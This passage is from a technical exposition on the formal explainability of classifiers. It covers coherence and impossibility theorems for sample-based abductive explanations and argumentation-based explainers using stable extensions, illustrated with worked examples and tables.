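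The sample does not determine the classes of (1,0) and (1,1), so four classifiers fit it. The table gives the status of the two explanations under each classifier.

| Class of (1,0) | Class of (1,1) | Is {f2 = 0} sufficient for class 0? | Is {f2 = 1} sufficient for class 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | no |
| 0 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 1 | 0 (exclusive-or) | no | no |
| 1 | 1 | no | yes |

Both explanations are true of one of the four classifiers, the one that returns the value of f2. The explanations are coherent because such a classifier exists, even though it is not the one being explained.

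The 2024 paper by Amgoud and colleagues proves that if an explainer satisfies success, feasibility and coherence on a sample, then some classifier agrees with the original on that sample and has all the explanations as sufficient reasons over the entire feature space. This classifier gives any instance that matches an explanation the class which that explanation supports, and gives every other instance an arbitrary class. Coherence ensures that no instance receives two classes. The new classifier agrees with the original on the whole sample because every sampled instance matches its own explanation.

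If two explanations clash, no classifier can make both true, because an instance that matches both would need two classes. Coherence on a sample therefore means that at least one classifier that fits the data makes all the explanations true. With thirty binary features and ten thousand sampled instances, more than a billion instances remain outside the sample, and every way of classifying them fits the data equally well.

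### What a clash proves

If two explanations conflict, at least one of them must be false of the classifier. The conflict does not show which one, and both may be false.

The six-instance sample from the previous section, whose classifier returns 1 when f1 = f2 = 1 or f3 = f4 = 1, contains such a case. On this sample, {f1 = 1} is a minimal reason for class 1, and {f4 = 0} is a minimal reason for class 0. Four instances in the feature space match both:

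| Instance | Class | Explanation that fails there |
|---|---|---|
| (1,0,0,0) | 0 | {f1 = 1} |
| (1,0,1,0) | 0 | {f1 = 1} |
| (1,1,0,0) | 1 | {f4 = 0} |
| (1,1,1,0) | 1 | {f4 = 0} |

Each explanation fails at two of the four instances. If there are only two classes, exactly one of two clashing explanations fails at each instance that matches both. If there are more classes, the instance may belong to a third, and then both explanations fail.

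Anyone who can query the classifier can therefore refute at least one of two clashing explanations with a single query. Querying (1,0,0,0) shows that {f1 = 1} is false. It does not show that {f4 = 0} is true, and querying (1,1,0,0) or (1,1,1,0) would refute that explanation too.

In other clashes, only one of the explanations is false. On the same sample, {f3 = 1, f4 = 1} is a minimal reason for class 1 and {f1 = 0, f2 = 1} is a minimal reason for class 0. They clash at (0,1,1,1), which belongs to class 1, so the second explanation is false. The first is true over the whole feature space. An incoherent explainer can thus return some true explanations, while the coherent explainer in the exclusive-or example returns none.

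In their 2023 paper, Amgoud and colleagues built the whole feature space for five datasets, computed the minimal reasons on random samples of it, and counted the reasons that did not clash with any other. When the sample contained half of the feature space, the share without a clash ranged from 0.04% on a dataset about criminal reoffending to 3.48% on one about passengers of the *Titanic*. With 93.75% of the space, the share was still only between 39% and 67%. It reached 100% only when the sample was the entire space.

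Amgoud and colleagues treat these percentages as the proportion of correct explanations, but the two quantities can differ in either direction. The exclusive-or sample also contains half of its feature space. Its only minimal reasons, {f2 = 0} and {f2 = 1}, do not clash, so the share without a clash is 100%, although neither reason is true. In the six-instance sample, the count leaves out {f3 = 1, f4 = 1}, which is true. The experiment is good evidence that clashes are very common among minimal reasons, even in samples that cover far more of the feature space than anyone could collect in practice, but it does not establish how many of the reasons are true.

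### When some instances are impossible

The definition so far counts two explanations as clashing even if no real case could match both. Amgoud and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their percentages misleading, since real cases may occupy only a small part of the feature space. They add that it is usually hard to know whether this is so.

Cooper and Amgoud define a version of coherence for classifiers whose features obey stated constraints. An instance is possible if it satisfies all the constraints, and two explanations of different classes clash only if a possible instance matches both. Without constraints, every instance is possible and the definition reduces to the original.

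Their example of a genuine clash concerns a classifier that separates mammals from other animals. Suppose the explanation for classifying a mouse as a mammal is that mice feed their young milk, and the explanation for classifying an eagle as a non-mammal is that eagles lay eggs. A platypus does both. Since platypuses exist, the explanations clash under the constrained version too. If the classifier correctly labels the platypus as a mammal, the explanation for the eagle is the false one.

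Another of their classifiers has two features, whether a person is a woman and whether the person is pregnant, and returns 1 if at least one of them holds. Only women can be pregnant, which leaves three possible instances. Among these, {woman = 0} is a sufficient reason for class 0 because no man is pregnant, and {pregnant = 1} is a sufficient reason for class 1. Only a pregnant man would match both, so the two reasons clash under the original definition but not under the constrained one.

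The proof that sufficient reasons never clash also works when only some instances are possible. A reason then has to guarantee its class only among possible instances, but a clash also requires a possible instance that satisfies reasons for two different classes. That instance would have to belong to both classes, which is a contradiction.

Sample-based explanations can still clash, and whether they do may depend on facts about the world. Cooper and Amgoud give the example of a sample of four second-hand cars in which every car with a high-powered engine is expensive and the only red car is not. Explaining an expensive car's price by "high power" clashes with explaining the red car's price by "red" if a car can be both powerful and red, which their proof has to assume.

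The result is only as reliable as the list of constraints. Leaving out a true constraint produces clashes that do not matter, but adding a false one is more dangerous because it can hide real clashes. Someone who had never heard of the platypus might add the constraint that no egg-laying animal gives milk. The clash between the explanations of the mouse and the eagle would then disappear, although the explanation of the eagle would still be wrong. The crow's feathers and the antelope's milk present a similar choice. No bird in the zoo dataset gives milk, but deciding whether to rule out such an animal altogether requires knowledge of biology that the dataset does not contain.

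### Stability, agreement and written explanations

Researchers also want explanations to be stable, meaning that a small change to the input should not greatly change the explanation. Unlike coherence, which applies to any two inputs of different classes, stability applies only to inputs that are close together, whether or not they share a class.

Neither stability nor coherence implies the other. Suppose two college applicants both passed the exam and have work experience and good grades, and differ only in whether they have applied before. An explainer might justify one admission by {exam = 1, work = 1} and the other by {exam = 1, grades = 1}. Both are sufficient reasons over the whole feature space, so they cannot violate coherence. But the explainer is unstable, because it gives the two applicants different explanations when either explanation would have worked for both. An explainer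 that returns the empty explanation for every input is as stable as possible, but it violates coherence as soon as there are two classes to explain.

Suppose that x and x′ belong to different classes and differ on only one feature. Coherence requires their explanations to contradict each other, and if the explanations are feasible, they can do so only on that feature. If each instance has at least one explanation, every explanation of x and of x′ must therefore mention it. For x1 and x2 in the exclusive-or sample, this feature is f2. Over the whole feature space of the exclusive-or classifier, changing either feature changes the class, so every coherent explanation must mention both.

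A separate question is whether different explainers agree about the same input. Coherence compares the outputs of a single explainer, and two coherent explainers can clash with each other. Amgoud and colleagues give a sample with two binary features in which (0,0) and (1,0) belong to class 0 and (1,1) belongs to class 1. Two explainers could treat it as follows:

| Instance | Class | Explainer A | Explainer B |
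|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | {f1 = 0} | {f2 = 0} |
| (1,0) | 0 | {f2 = 0} | {f2 = 0} |
| (1,1) | 1 | {f1 = 1, f2 = 1} | {f2 = 1} |

Each explainer is coherent, but A's explanation {f1 = 0} for class 0 and B's explanation {f2 = 1} for class 1 both match the unsampled instance (0,1), so one of them must be false there.

Their disagreement about (0,0) does not by itself show an error, since {f1 = 0} and {f2 = 0} would both be true if (0,1) belonged to class 0. Likewise, an admitted applicant can have three minimal sufficient reasons, and explainers that return different ones are all correct. Agreement is also weak evidence of correctness, because two copies of the same faulty explainer always agree.

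Some models explain their answers in ordinary language, and these explanations can contradict each other. In *Make Up Your Mind!* (2020), an early paper on this problem, Camburu and co-authors gave the example of a model that justifies one answer by saying that there is a dog in an image and another by saying that there is no dog in the same image. They found that a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and to explain its judgements, could produce many contradictory explanations.

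Coherence requires explanations of different classes to contradict each other, but in that case the contradiction is a fault, because the two statements about the dog describe the same image and at least one of them must be false of it. In the terms used for sets of literals, this is a failure of feasibility. Feasible explanations of the same instance can never contradict each other, since all of them are parts of that instance.

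Two written explanations would clash if they supported different answers and could both be true of a single input. For example, a model might approve one loan "because the applicant has a steady job" and refuse another "because the applicant has large debts". These statements do not contradict each other, so a search for contradictions would miss the problem, which concerns applicants with both a steady job and large debts. Clashes are also harder to establish between written explanations than between sets of literals. A set of literals applies to every instance that contains it, but the writer of "because the applicant has large debts" may not have meant that large debts always lead to refusal.

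## Why success, coherence and short explanations conflict on a sample

Over the whole feature space, an explainer that returns sufficient reasons automatically satisfies success and coherence. On a sample, an explainer can still satisfy both, but only if it may return explanations longer than the sample requires. In 2023, Amgoud and colleagues proved that no explainer restricted to minimal sample-based reasons satisfies both success and coherence.

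The theorem covers any explainer that returns only minimal reasons for an instance, whether it returns all of them, some or none. Such an explainer does not have to fail on every sample. On the exclusive-or sample from the previous sections, it can return {f2 = 0} and {f2 = 1}, which do not clash. But an axiom has to hold for every classifier and every sample, so one sample on which every such explainer fails is enough to prove the theorem.

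### Where minimality enters

The abstract of the 2023 paper states that functions which generate abductive explanations from a sample "cannot satisfy two desirable properties at the same time", namely success and coherence. It does not mention minimality, and without that requirement the claim is false. If an abductive explanation may be any set of literals that guarantees the class on the sample, an explainer can satisfy both properties by always returning the whole instance, because the complete descriptions of two different instances always contradict each other.

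The claim is correct in the paper because the paper defines abductive explanations as minimal. This restriction is easier to see in ANITI's *Empowering Data-driven AI by Argumentation and Persuasion*, slides about the research chair Amgoud held at this AI institute in Toulouse. There the impossibility applies to explainers that generate "(a subset of) prime implicants", which are minimal by definition.

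The omission affects the practical conclusion. Amgoud and colleagues conclude in 2023 that an explainer can either explain every instance and risk being wrong, or give correct explanations for only some instances. A third option is to allow longer explanations, but their definition of an explainer excludes it.

A year later, Amgoud and colleagues made minimality an axiom too, under the name irreducibility. In this form, the theorem is that no explainer satisfies feasibility, success, coherence and irreducibility together.

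The two versions have almost the same content. Feasibility, success and coherence together imply validity, as we have seen, and an explainer with feasibility, validity and irreducibility returns only minimal sample-based reasons. The 2023 theorem therefore rules out an explainer with feasibility, success, coherence and irreducibility. The 2023 paper also requires the sample to contain every class, but the counterexample below meets that condition. The later version has the advantage of listing every property one could give up.

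### A counterexample with three classes

The proof that Amgoud and colleagues give uses two binary features and a sample of three instances, each in a class of its own.

| Instance | f1 | f2 | Class | Minimal sample-based reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | {f2 = 1} |
| x2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | {f1 = 1} |
| x3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | {f1 = 0, f2 = 0} |

Suppose that an explainer satisfies all four axioms.

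1. By feasibility, every explanation of x1 is one of its four subsets: ∅, {f1 = 0}, {f2 = 1} and {f1 = 0, f2 = 1}.
2. Validity follows from the other axioms, and it excludes ∅ and {f1 = 0}, because both match x3.
3. Irreducibility excludes {f1 = 0, f2 = 1}. Without f1 = 0, the remaining literal f2 = 1 still matches no sampled instance of another class.
4. By success, the explainer must return something for x1, so it returns {f2 = 1}.
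5. The same steps apply to x2. Both ∅ and {f2 = 0} match x3, and {f1 = 1, f2 = 0} contains an unnecessary literal, which leaves {f1 = 1}.
6. The set {f1 = 1, f2 = 1} is consistent, so the explanations of x1 and x2 clash. This violates coherence.

Let f1 mean "has a guarantor" and f2 "owns a home". A bank's model assigns x1 a large loan, x2 a small loan and x3 no loan. The shortest reason for the large loan is that the applicant owns a home, and the shortest reason for the small loan is that the applicant has a guarantor. These reasons imply different loans for a homeowner with a guarantor, but the sample contains no such applicant.

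The explanations clash because they use different features, and two explanations can contradict each other only on a feature that both mention. Adding f1 = 0 to the explanation of x1 would give them such a feature, but irreducibility forbids it because no sampled instance shows that f1 = 0 is needed. Only (1,1) could show this, and it is also the instance where the two explanations clash.

### A counterexample with two classes

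Many classifiers have only two classes, such as "accept" and "refuse". The conflict arises for them too, although the counterexample needs a third feature.

| Instance (f1, f2, f3) | Class | Minimal sample-based reason |
|---|---|---|
| (0,1,0) | 0 | {f2 = 1} |
| (1,0,1) | 1 | {f1 = 1} |
| (0,0,0) | 1 | {f2 = 0, f3 = 0} |
| (0,0,1) | 0 | {f1 = 0, f3 = 1} |

An explanation of (0,1,0) must exclude both instances of class 1, (0,0,0) and (1,0,1). Since (0,1,0) differs from (0,0,0) only on f2, every valid explanation contains f2 = 1. This literal also excludes (1,0,1), so {f2 = 1} is the only minimal reason.

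An explanation of (1,0,1) must exclude both instances of class 0. The instance (1,0,1) differs from (0,0,1) only on f1, so every valid explanation contains f1 = 1. This literal also excludes (0,1,0), so {f1 = 1} is the only minimal reason.

These two reasons support different classes, and both match the unsampled instances (1,1,0) and (1,1,1). An explainer that returns only minimal reasons must therefore violate coherence or leave one of the two instances unexplained. No other pair of reasons in the table conflicts.

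The two-class example needs a third feature to distinguish the two instances that replace x3. In the three-class example, x3 alone rules out f1 = 0 as an explanation for x1 and f2 = 0 as an explanation for x2, because its class differs from both of theirs. With two classes, no single instance can do this, so (0,0,0) rules out the alternatives for (0,1,0), and (0,0,1) rules them out for (1,0,1). Both (0,0,0) and (0,0,1) have f1 = 0 and f2 = 0, so they can differ only in a third feature.

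With two classes and only two binary features, no sample produces the conflict. A sample of all four instances is the whole feature space, so its minimal reasons cannot clash. On any smaller sample, we can choose a minimal reason for each instance so that none of them clash.

### When instances have several minimal reasons

In both counterexamples, each instance has only one minimal reason, so the explainer has nothing to choose from. Having more minimal reasons does not always help, as the running example in the 2023 paper shows. It has four binary features, three classes and seven instances, most of which have two or three minimal reasons.

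| Instance (f0, f1, f2, f3) | Class | Minimal sample-based reasons |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = (0,0,1,0) | 1 | {f1 = 0}; {f0 = 0, f2 = 1} |
| x2 = (0,0,1,1) | 1 | {f1 = 0}; {f0 = 0, f2 = 1}; {f2 = 1, f3 = 1} |
| x3 = (0,1,0,0) | 0 | {f2 = 0, f3 = 0}; {f0 = 0, f1 = 1, f3 = 0} |
| x4 = (0,1,0,1) | 2 | {f2 = 0, f3 = 1} |
| x5 = (0,1,1,1) | 1 | {f0 = 0, f2 = 1}; {f2 = 1, f3 = 1} |
| x6 = (1,1,0,1) | 2 | {f0 = 1}; {f2 = 0, f3 = 1} |
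| x7 = (1,1,1,0) | 2 | {f0 = 1}; {f1 = 1, f2 = 1, f3 = 0} |

We can try to pick one reason for each instance without causing a clash:

- The only option for x4 is {f2 = 0, f3 = 1}.
- That reason clashes with {f1 = 0}, so x1 must have {f0 = 0, f2 = 1}.
- The choice for x1 clashes with {f0 = 0, f1 = 1, f3 = 0}, so x3 must have {f2 = 0, f3 = 0}.
- For x7, {f0 = 1} clashes with the reason for x3, and {f1 = 1, f2 = 1, f3 = 0} clashes with the reason for x1.

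No selection works, so this example proves the theorem too. It also shows that comparing explanations two at a time can be misleading. Any two of these four instances can be given reasons that do not clash, but once x4 and x3 have their reasons, x1 and x7 no longer can.

Even x1 and x7 are compatible on their own, with the reasons {f0 = 0, f2 = 1} and {f0 = 1}, but the reason for x3 rules out {f0 = 1}. The largest clash-free selections that Amgoud and colleagues find explain six of the seven instances.

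### Giving up one of the four axioms

An explainer can satisfy any three of the four axioms. The table shows one way to do so on the three-class sample.

| Axiom given up | x1 = (0,1), class 0 | x2 = (1,0), class 1 | x3 = (0,0), class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | no explanation | {f1 = 1} | {f1 = 0, f2 = 0} |
| Coherence | {f2 = 1} | {f1 = 1} | {f1 = 0, f2 = 0} |
| Irreducibility | {f1 = 0, f2 = 1} | {f1 = 1} | {f1 = 0, f2 = 0} |
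| Feasibility | {f1 = 1, f2 = 0} | {f1 = 0, f2 = 0} | {f1 = 0, f2 = 1} |

Giving up the success requirement leaves someone without an explanation. The sample gives no reason to explain x1 rather than x2, since leaving either one unexplained removes the clash.

Without coherence, everyone gets a short explanation, but at least one of these explanations is false of the classifier. The homeowner and the applicant with a guarantor cannot tell whose is false unless somebody queries the model on (1,1).

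Without irreducibility, the explainer can remove the clash by lengthening one explanation. The bank now says that x1 received the large loan because she owns a home and has no guarantor. No sampled instance supports the added literal. If the model also gives a large loan to homeowners with guarantors, then {f2 = 1} was already true, and the false explanation is {f1 = 1}, which the explainer left unchanged.

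Giving up irreducibility is not enough to make explanations coherent. ANITI lists a type of sample-based explanation that is guaranteed to be neither irreducible nor coherent. A valid explanation qualifies unless another valid one covers all the same sampled instances and more, so these explanations can contain unnecessary literals and still clash with one another.

Giving up feasibility is the least attractive option. In the last row, each instance receives the complete description of an instance from another class. This works on any sample with at least two classes, since we can pick one instance from each class and explain every instance of a class by the one picked from the next class. The descriptions contradict each other, so coherence holds. They are also irreducible, because they are invalid and invalid explanations always count as irreducible. Requiring validity as well brings the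 conflict back even without feasibility, because {f2 = 1} and {f1 = 1} are the only valid and irreducible sets of literals for classes 0 and 1 on this sample.

Amgoud and colleagues recommend giving up irreducibility. They argue for keeping success because legislators support a right to explanation, and for keeping coherence because explanations need to be free of errors. The argument for success is straightforward where such a right exists, but the one for coherence is weaker because coherent explanations can all be false.

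### Why the conflict disappears on the whole feature space

The theorem also depends on the sample omitting part of the feature space. Suppose we add (1,1) to the three-class sample, which then covers the whole space. The classifier must assign (1,1) to one of the three classes, and each assignment lengthens at least one explanation.

| Class of (1,1) | Minimal reason for x1 | Minimal reason for x2 |
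|---|---|---|
| 0 | {f2 = 1} | {f1 = 1, f2 = 0} |
| 1 | {f1 = 0, f2 = 1} | {f1 = 1} |
| 2 | {f1 = 0, f2 = 1} | {f1 = 1, f2 = 0} |

None of these pairs conflicts. For example, if (1,1) belongs to class 1, then {f2 = 1} is not a reason for class 0. The explanation also needs f1 = 0, so irreducibility now permits the longer explanation.

The theorem still applies to an explainer that consults the whole feature space if the axioms refer only to the smaller sample. If (1,1) belongs to class 1 but is not in the sample, such an explainer returns {f1 = 0, f2 = 1} for x1. This is the true minimal reason, but it violates irreducibility because the sample contains no counterexample to dropping f1 = 0.

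### The remaining axioms

The other five of the ten axioms concern how many explanations an explainer returns, how long they are, and what happens when the sample grows. We write L_S(x) for the explanations that an explainer L returns for x from the sample S, which must contain x.

- **Completeness:** if E ⊆ x and no y in S has both E ⊆ y and κ(y) ≠ κ(x), then E is in L_S(x).
- **Strong completeness:** if E ⊆ x and no y in the feature space has both E ⊆ y and κ(y) ≠ κ(x), then E is in L_S(x).
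- **Strong irreducibility:** for every E in L_S(x) and every literal l in E, some y in the feature space has both E \ {l} ⊆ y and κ(y) ≠ κ(x).
- **Monotonicity:** if S ⊆ S′, then L_S(x) ⊆ L_S′(x).
- **Counter-monotonicity:** if S ⊆ S′, then L_S′(x) ⊆ L_S(x).

Despite their name, both strong axioms are easier to satisfy than the plain ones. Strong completeness does not require an explainer to return reasons that hold only on the sample, and strong irreducibility lets an instance outside the sample show that a literal is needed.

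Monotonicity means that new data never lead the explainer to withdraw an explanation, which is very demanding when combined with feasibility and validity. The explainer must return every explanation it gives from a small sample again from the whole feature space, where validity requires a true sufficient reason. An explainer that sees only the sample's labels can be sure of this only when the sample contains every instance that matches the explanation. For most samples, few explanations other than the whole instance meet this condition.

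Counter-monotonicity means that adding data never produces new explanations. It follows from feasibility, validity and completeness. An explainer with these three properties returns every set of literals that the sample does not refute, and adding data can only refute more of these sets.

An explainer that satisfies both monotonicity and counter-monotonicity must return the same explanations for x from every sample used to explain x, because each of those samples includes the one-instance sample {x}.

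### Which axioms exclude each other

Amgoud and colleagues give five minimal incompatible sets of axioms. The sets are minimal given feasibility and validity, so an explainer that keeps those two can resolve each conflict by giving up any one of the other axioms in the set.

| Set | Axioms | Source of the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| I1 | feasibility, success, coherence, irreducibility | the only short explanations may clash |
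| I2 | feasibility, coherence, completeness | the explainer must return explanations that clash |
| I3 | strong irreducibility, strong completeness | the explainer must return true reasons that contain unnecessary literals |
| I4 | feasibility, validity, success, irreducibility, monotonicity | the explainer must keep a short explanation that new data refute |
| I5 | feasibility, validity, success, irreducibility, counter-monotonicity | the explainer may not introduce the longer explanation that new data require |

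The three-class sample proves I2 as well as I1, since completeness obliges the explainer to return both {f2 = 1} and {f1 = 1}.

For I3, suppose again that the classifier puts (1,1) in class 0. Then both {f2 = 1} and {f1 = 0, f2 = 1} are sufficient reasons for the class of x1 over the whole feature space. Strong completeness requires both, but strong irreducibility forbids the longer one. This conflict does not depend on missing data, so it remains when the sample is the whole feature space.

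We can prove I4 and I5 with the exclusive-or classifier. From the sample {(0,0), (0,1)}, an explainer with feasibility, validity, success and irreducibility can return only {f2 = 0} for (0,0). After we add (1,0), it can return only {f1 = 0, f2 = 0}. This change violates monotonicity because the explainer drops the old explanation, and it violates counter-monotonicity because the explainer adds a new one.

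The paper claims that these are the only minimal conflicts once feasibility and validity are required, but the list omits the conflict between validity, completeness and monotonicity, which cannot all hold together. In the exclusive-or sample, completeness requires {f2 = 0} as an explanation of (0,0). Adding (1,0) refutes this explanation, but monotonicity requires the explainer to keep it, so validity fails. These three axioms contain none of the five listed sets, even with feasibility added. The conflict is closely related to I2, because an explainer with feasibility, validity and monotonicity returns only true sufficient reasons. It is therefore also coherent, and I2 then rules out completeness. The paper does not list the implication from feasibility, validity and monotonicity to coherence among those it proves. The missing conflict still follows from the paper's own results, which show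 that the only explainer with feasibility, validity and completeness violates monotonicity.

### Which axioms an explainer can combine

The omission does not affect the list of maximal compatible sets, which are sets that conflict if any other axiom is added. All five of these sets include feasibility and validity.

| Set | Axioms besides feasibility and validity | What the explainer does |
|---|---|---|
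| C1 | success, completeness, strong completeness, counter-monotonicity | returns every sample-based sufficient reason |
| C2 | success, irreducibility, strong irreducibility | returns one or more minimal sample-based reasons for each instance |
| C3 | success, coherence, strong completeness, monotonicity, counter-monotonicity | returns every sufficient reason over the whole feature space |
| C4 | success, coherence, strong irreducibility, monotonicity, counter-monotonicity | returns one or more minimal sufficient reasons over the whole feature space |
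| C5 | coherence, irreducibility, strong irreducibility, monotonicity, counter-monotonicity | returns nothing, unless the classifier has only one output |

An explainer that works from a sample can follow C1 or C2, but it loses coherence either way. C1 returns every candidate, including long and false ones, while C2 returns only short candidates, which may also be false.

C3 and C4 keep both success and coherence, and every explanation is true of the classifier. But the explainer needs to know how the classifier behaves on the whole feature space, and samples were introduced to avoid that search.

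C5 gives up success to keep explanations short and coherent, but its axioms together rule out every explanation. From the sample {x}, irreducibility permits only the empty explanation, because the sample has no instance of another class to show that a literal is needed. Counter-monotonicity prevents larger samples from adding any others. Once the sample contains another class, validity excludes the empty explanation too, and by monotonicity the explainer could not have returned it for the smaller sample either. An explainer that gives up success but still returns some short, coherent explanations must therefore violate monotonicity or counter-monotonicity.

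A maximal set of axioms is not necessarily the most useful one to aim for. The explainer that returns the whole instance satisfies exactly the axioms that C3 and C4 share, so it satisfies neither set in full. But it needs only the instance, and it satisfies success and coherence on every sample.

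## Explainers that give up success

An explainer whose explanations are always minimal and coherent must return nothing for some instances of some samples. How many instances it leaves unexplained depends on how it handles clashes between explanations. Amgoud proposed the first explainer of this kind in 2021, and it discards every explanation that clashes with another. Her 2023 paper with Muller and Trenquier places this explainer in a family of fourteen, most of which discard fewer explanations.

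### The cautious function

The 2021 function takes all the minimal sample-based reasons for an instance and returns those that do not clash with any minimal reason for a sampled instance of another class. Amgoud and colleagues later called it "very cautious".

On the exclusive-or sample from the earlier sections, the function returns both minimal reasons, which do not clash but are false of the classifier.

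On other samples it returns nothing. Amgoud gave an example in her November 2021 talk with a sample of seven people for the hiking classifier mentioned earlier.

| Person | Vacation | Concert | Meeting | Exhibition | Hikes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no |
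| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |

Everyone in this sample has either a vacation or a meeting, but not both. Hiking therefore has two minimal reasons, {vacation = 1} and {meeting = 0}, and not hiking has three, {vacation = 0}, {meeting = 1} and {concert = 1, exhibition = 0}.

Each of the five reasons clashes with at least one other. {vacation = 0} clashes with {meeting = 0}, and {meeting = 1} clashes with {vacation = 1} because someone with both a meeting and a vacation would match both. The reason about the concert and the exhibition clashes with both reasons for hiking, since someone could match it and either of them. The cautious function therefore discards all five and gives no one an explanation.

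Coherence does not require leaving so much unexplained here. An explainer that used only {vacation = 0} and {vacation = 1} would explain the predictions for all seven people without a clash, and so would one that used only the two reasons about meetings. The sample does not show which pair is true of the classifier, if either is. Amgoud's talk already suggested choosing one of the two pairs, and the 2023 paper develops the idea of choosing between sets of compatible reasons.

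### Arguments, attacks and stable extensions

The method comes from argumentation theory, a branch of AI that studies how to draw conclusions from conflicting reasons. Amgoud and colleagues build arguments from the sample, find the conflicts between them, and then decide which arguments to accept.

An argument is a pair (E, c), where E is a set of literals and c is a class. It has to meet three conditions:

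- at least one sampled instance contains E;
- every sampled instance that contains E belongs to class c;
- no proper subset of E meets the other two conditions.

The reasons in these arguments are exactly the minimal sample-based reasons for the sampled instances. One argument can explain several instances, because it is not tied to any particular one. Requiring that some sampled instance contain E excludes sets that match no data. Such a set would otherwise count as a reason for every class, because no sampled instance could contradict it.

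Two arguments attack each other when they support different classes and their reasons clash. Attacks are always mutual, and no argument attacks itself.

A set of arguments is conflict-free if none of its members attack each other. It is a stable extension if its members also attack every argument outside it. Phan Minh Dung introduced this notion in 1995. A stable extension is one way to settle all the conflicts, because its arguments can be accepted together and give reasons to reject all the others.

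Stable extensions do not exist for every pattern of attacks. If three arguments form a circle in which each attacks only the next, no set of them is stable. *A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models* (2026), which also derives arguments from a dataset, uses a weaker notion called semi-stable extensions for this reason. Here attacks are mutual, so a stable extension always exists. We can start with any argument and keep adding others until every remaining one would cause a conflict. Each argument left out then conflicts with a member of the set, and that member attacks it, so the set is stable. Since we can start with any argument, every argument belongs to at least one stable extension.

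### Eight arguments and nine extensions

The 2023 paper illustrates the method with the seven-instance sample from the previous section. The sample has four binary features, three classes and eight arguments.

| Argument | Reason | Class | Instances it explains | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | {f2 = 0, f3 = 0} | 0 | x3 | a4, a6 |
| a2 | {f0 = 0, f1 = 1, f3 = 0} | 0 | x3 | a5, a8 |
| a3 | {f2 = 1, f3 = 1} | 1 | x2, x5 | a6 |
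| a4 | {f1 = 0} | 1 | x1, x2 | a1, a6, a7 |
| a5 | {f0 = 0, f2 = 1} | 1 | x1, x2, x5 | a2, a8 |
| a6 | {f0 = 1} | 2 | x6, x7 | a1, a3, a4 |
| a7 | {f2 = 0, f3 = 1} | 2 | x4, x6 | a4 |
| a8 | {f1 = 1, f2 = 1, f3 = 0} | 2 | x7 | a2, a5 |

The attacks divide the arguments into two groups. In one group, a2, a5 and a8 all attack each other and nothing else, so every stable extension contains exactly one of them. The other five arguments can be combined in three ways: {a1, a3, a7}, {a3, a4} or {a6, a7}. Three choices from each group give nine stable extensions.

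| Extension | Arguments | Classes covered | Instances left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | a1, a2, a3, a7 | 0, 1, 2 | x1, x7 |
| E2 | a1, a3, a5, a7 | 0, 1, 2 | x7 |
| E3 | a1, a3, a7, a8 | 0, 1, 2 | x1 |
| E4 | a2, a3, a4 | 0, 1 | x4, x6, x7 |
| E5 | a3, a4, a5 | 1 | x3, x4, x6, x7 |
| E6 | a3, a4, a8 | 1, 2 | x3, x4, x6 |
| E7 | a2, a6, a7 | 0, 2 | x1, x2, x5 |
| E8 | a5, a6, a7 | 1, 2 | x3 |
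| E9 | a6, a7, a8 | 2 | x1, x2, x3, x5 |

No extension explains all seven instances. E2, E3 and E8 come closest, and each leaves out a different one.

### Choosing extensions and accepting arguments

Amgoud and colleagues leave open both the selection function, which determines which stable extensions to keep, and the inference rule, which determines which arguments to accept from them. The universal rule accepts an argument if it appears in all the extensions kept, while the existential rule accepts it if it appears in at least one. The explainer then gives each instance the reasons of all accepted arguments that match it.

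The paper defines seven selection functions. The table shows the result of combining each with the universal rule on the seven-instance sample.

| Selection function | Extensions it keeps | Kept here | Arguments in all of them | Instances left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | all | E1 to E9 | none | all seven |
| Card | those with the most arguments | E1, E2, E3 | a1, a3, a7 | x1, x7 |
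| Incl_i | those whose explained instances are not a proper subset of another extension's | E2, E3, E8 | a7 | x1, x2, x3, x5, x7 |
| Card_i | those that explain the most instances | E2, E3, E8 | a7 | x1, x2, x3, x5, x7 |
| Incl_c | those whose classes are not a proper subset of another extension's | E1, E2, E3 | a1, a3, a7 | x1, x7 |
| Card_c | those that cover the most classes | E1, E2, E3 | a1, a3, a7 | x1, x7 |
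| Mix | among those kept by Card_i, the ones that cover the most classes | E2, E3 | a1, a3, a7 | x1, x7 |

Max with the universal rule is the cautious function of 2021. An unattacked argument belongs to every stable extension. But if an argument b attacks a, at least one extension contains b and therefore excludes a. So only unattacked arguments belong to every extension, and this sample has no unattacked arguments.

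Card_i explains only two of the seven instances here, although its purpose is to explain as many as possible. Each of the three extensions it keeps explains six instances, but they share only a7, which explains just x4 and x6. The other five instances go unexplained because Card_i requires agreement among the tied extensions. An explainer that broke the tie by keeping only E2 would explain every instance except x7 and still be coherent. However, choosing E2 over E3 would be arbitrary, and x7 would lack an explanation only because of that choice.

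The hiking sample shows the same effect more strongly. Its stable extensions are the three reasons for not hiking, the two reasons for hiking, the two reasons about vacations, and the two reasons about meetings. Card_i keeps the last two extensions, and either one would explain everyone. They share no argument, so the universal rule accepts nothing and explains nobody.

Under the existential rule, all seven selection functions explain every instance of the seven-instance sample, but none does so coherently. Even Mix, which keeps only E2 and E3, accepts both a5 and a8. Their reasons both match the unsampled instance (0,1,1,0), but one supports class 1 and the other class 2.

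### Which combinations satisfy which property

The universal rule always gives coherent explanations, because every argument it accepts belongs to each of the extensions kept, and no two members of the same extension attack each other. The explainer returns only minimal reasons, so it cannot also satisfy success, by the impossibility theorem of the previous section.

The existential rule violates coherence whenever the selection function keeps at least two different extensions, E and E′. Some argument in E is missing from E′, since otherwise E′ would contain all of E plus other arguments that E attacks. By the definition of a stable extension, some member of E′ attacks the missing argument, and the existential rule accepts both arguments.

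Whether the existential rule satisfies success depends on the selection function. It does with Max, because every argument belongs to some stable extension and the explainer therefore returns every minimal sample-based reason. The 2023 paper states that no other combination satisfies success, but its definitions allow one more, Incl_i with the existential rule. Any sampled instance has an argument that explains it, and that argument belongs to some extension E. Incl_i keeps either E or another extension that explains everything E does and more, so the instance receives an explanation.

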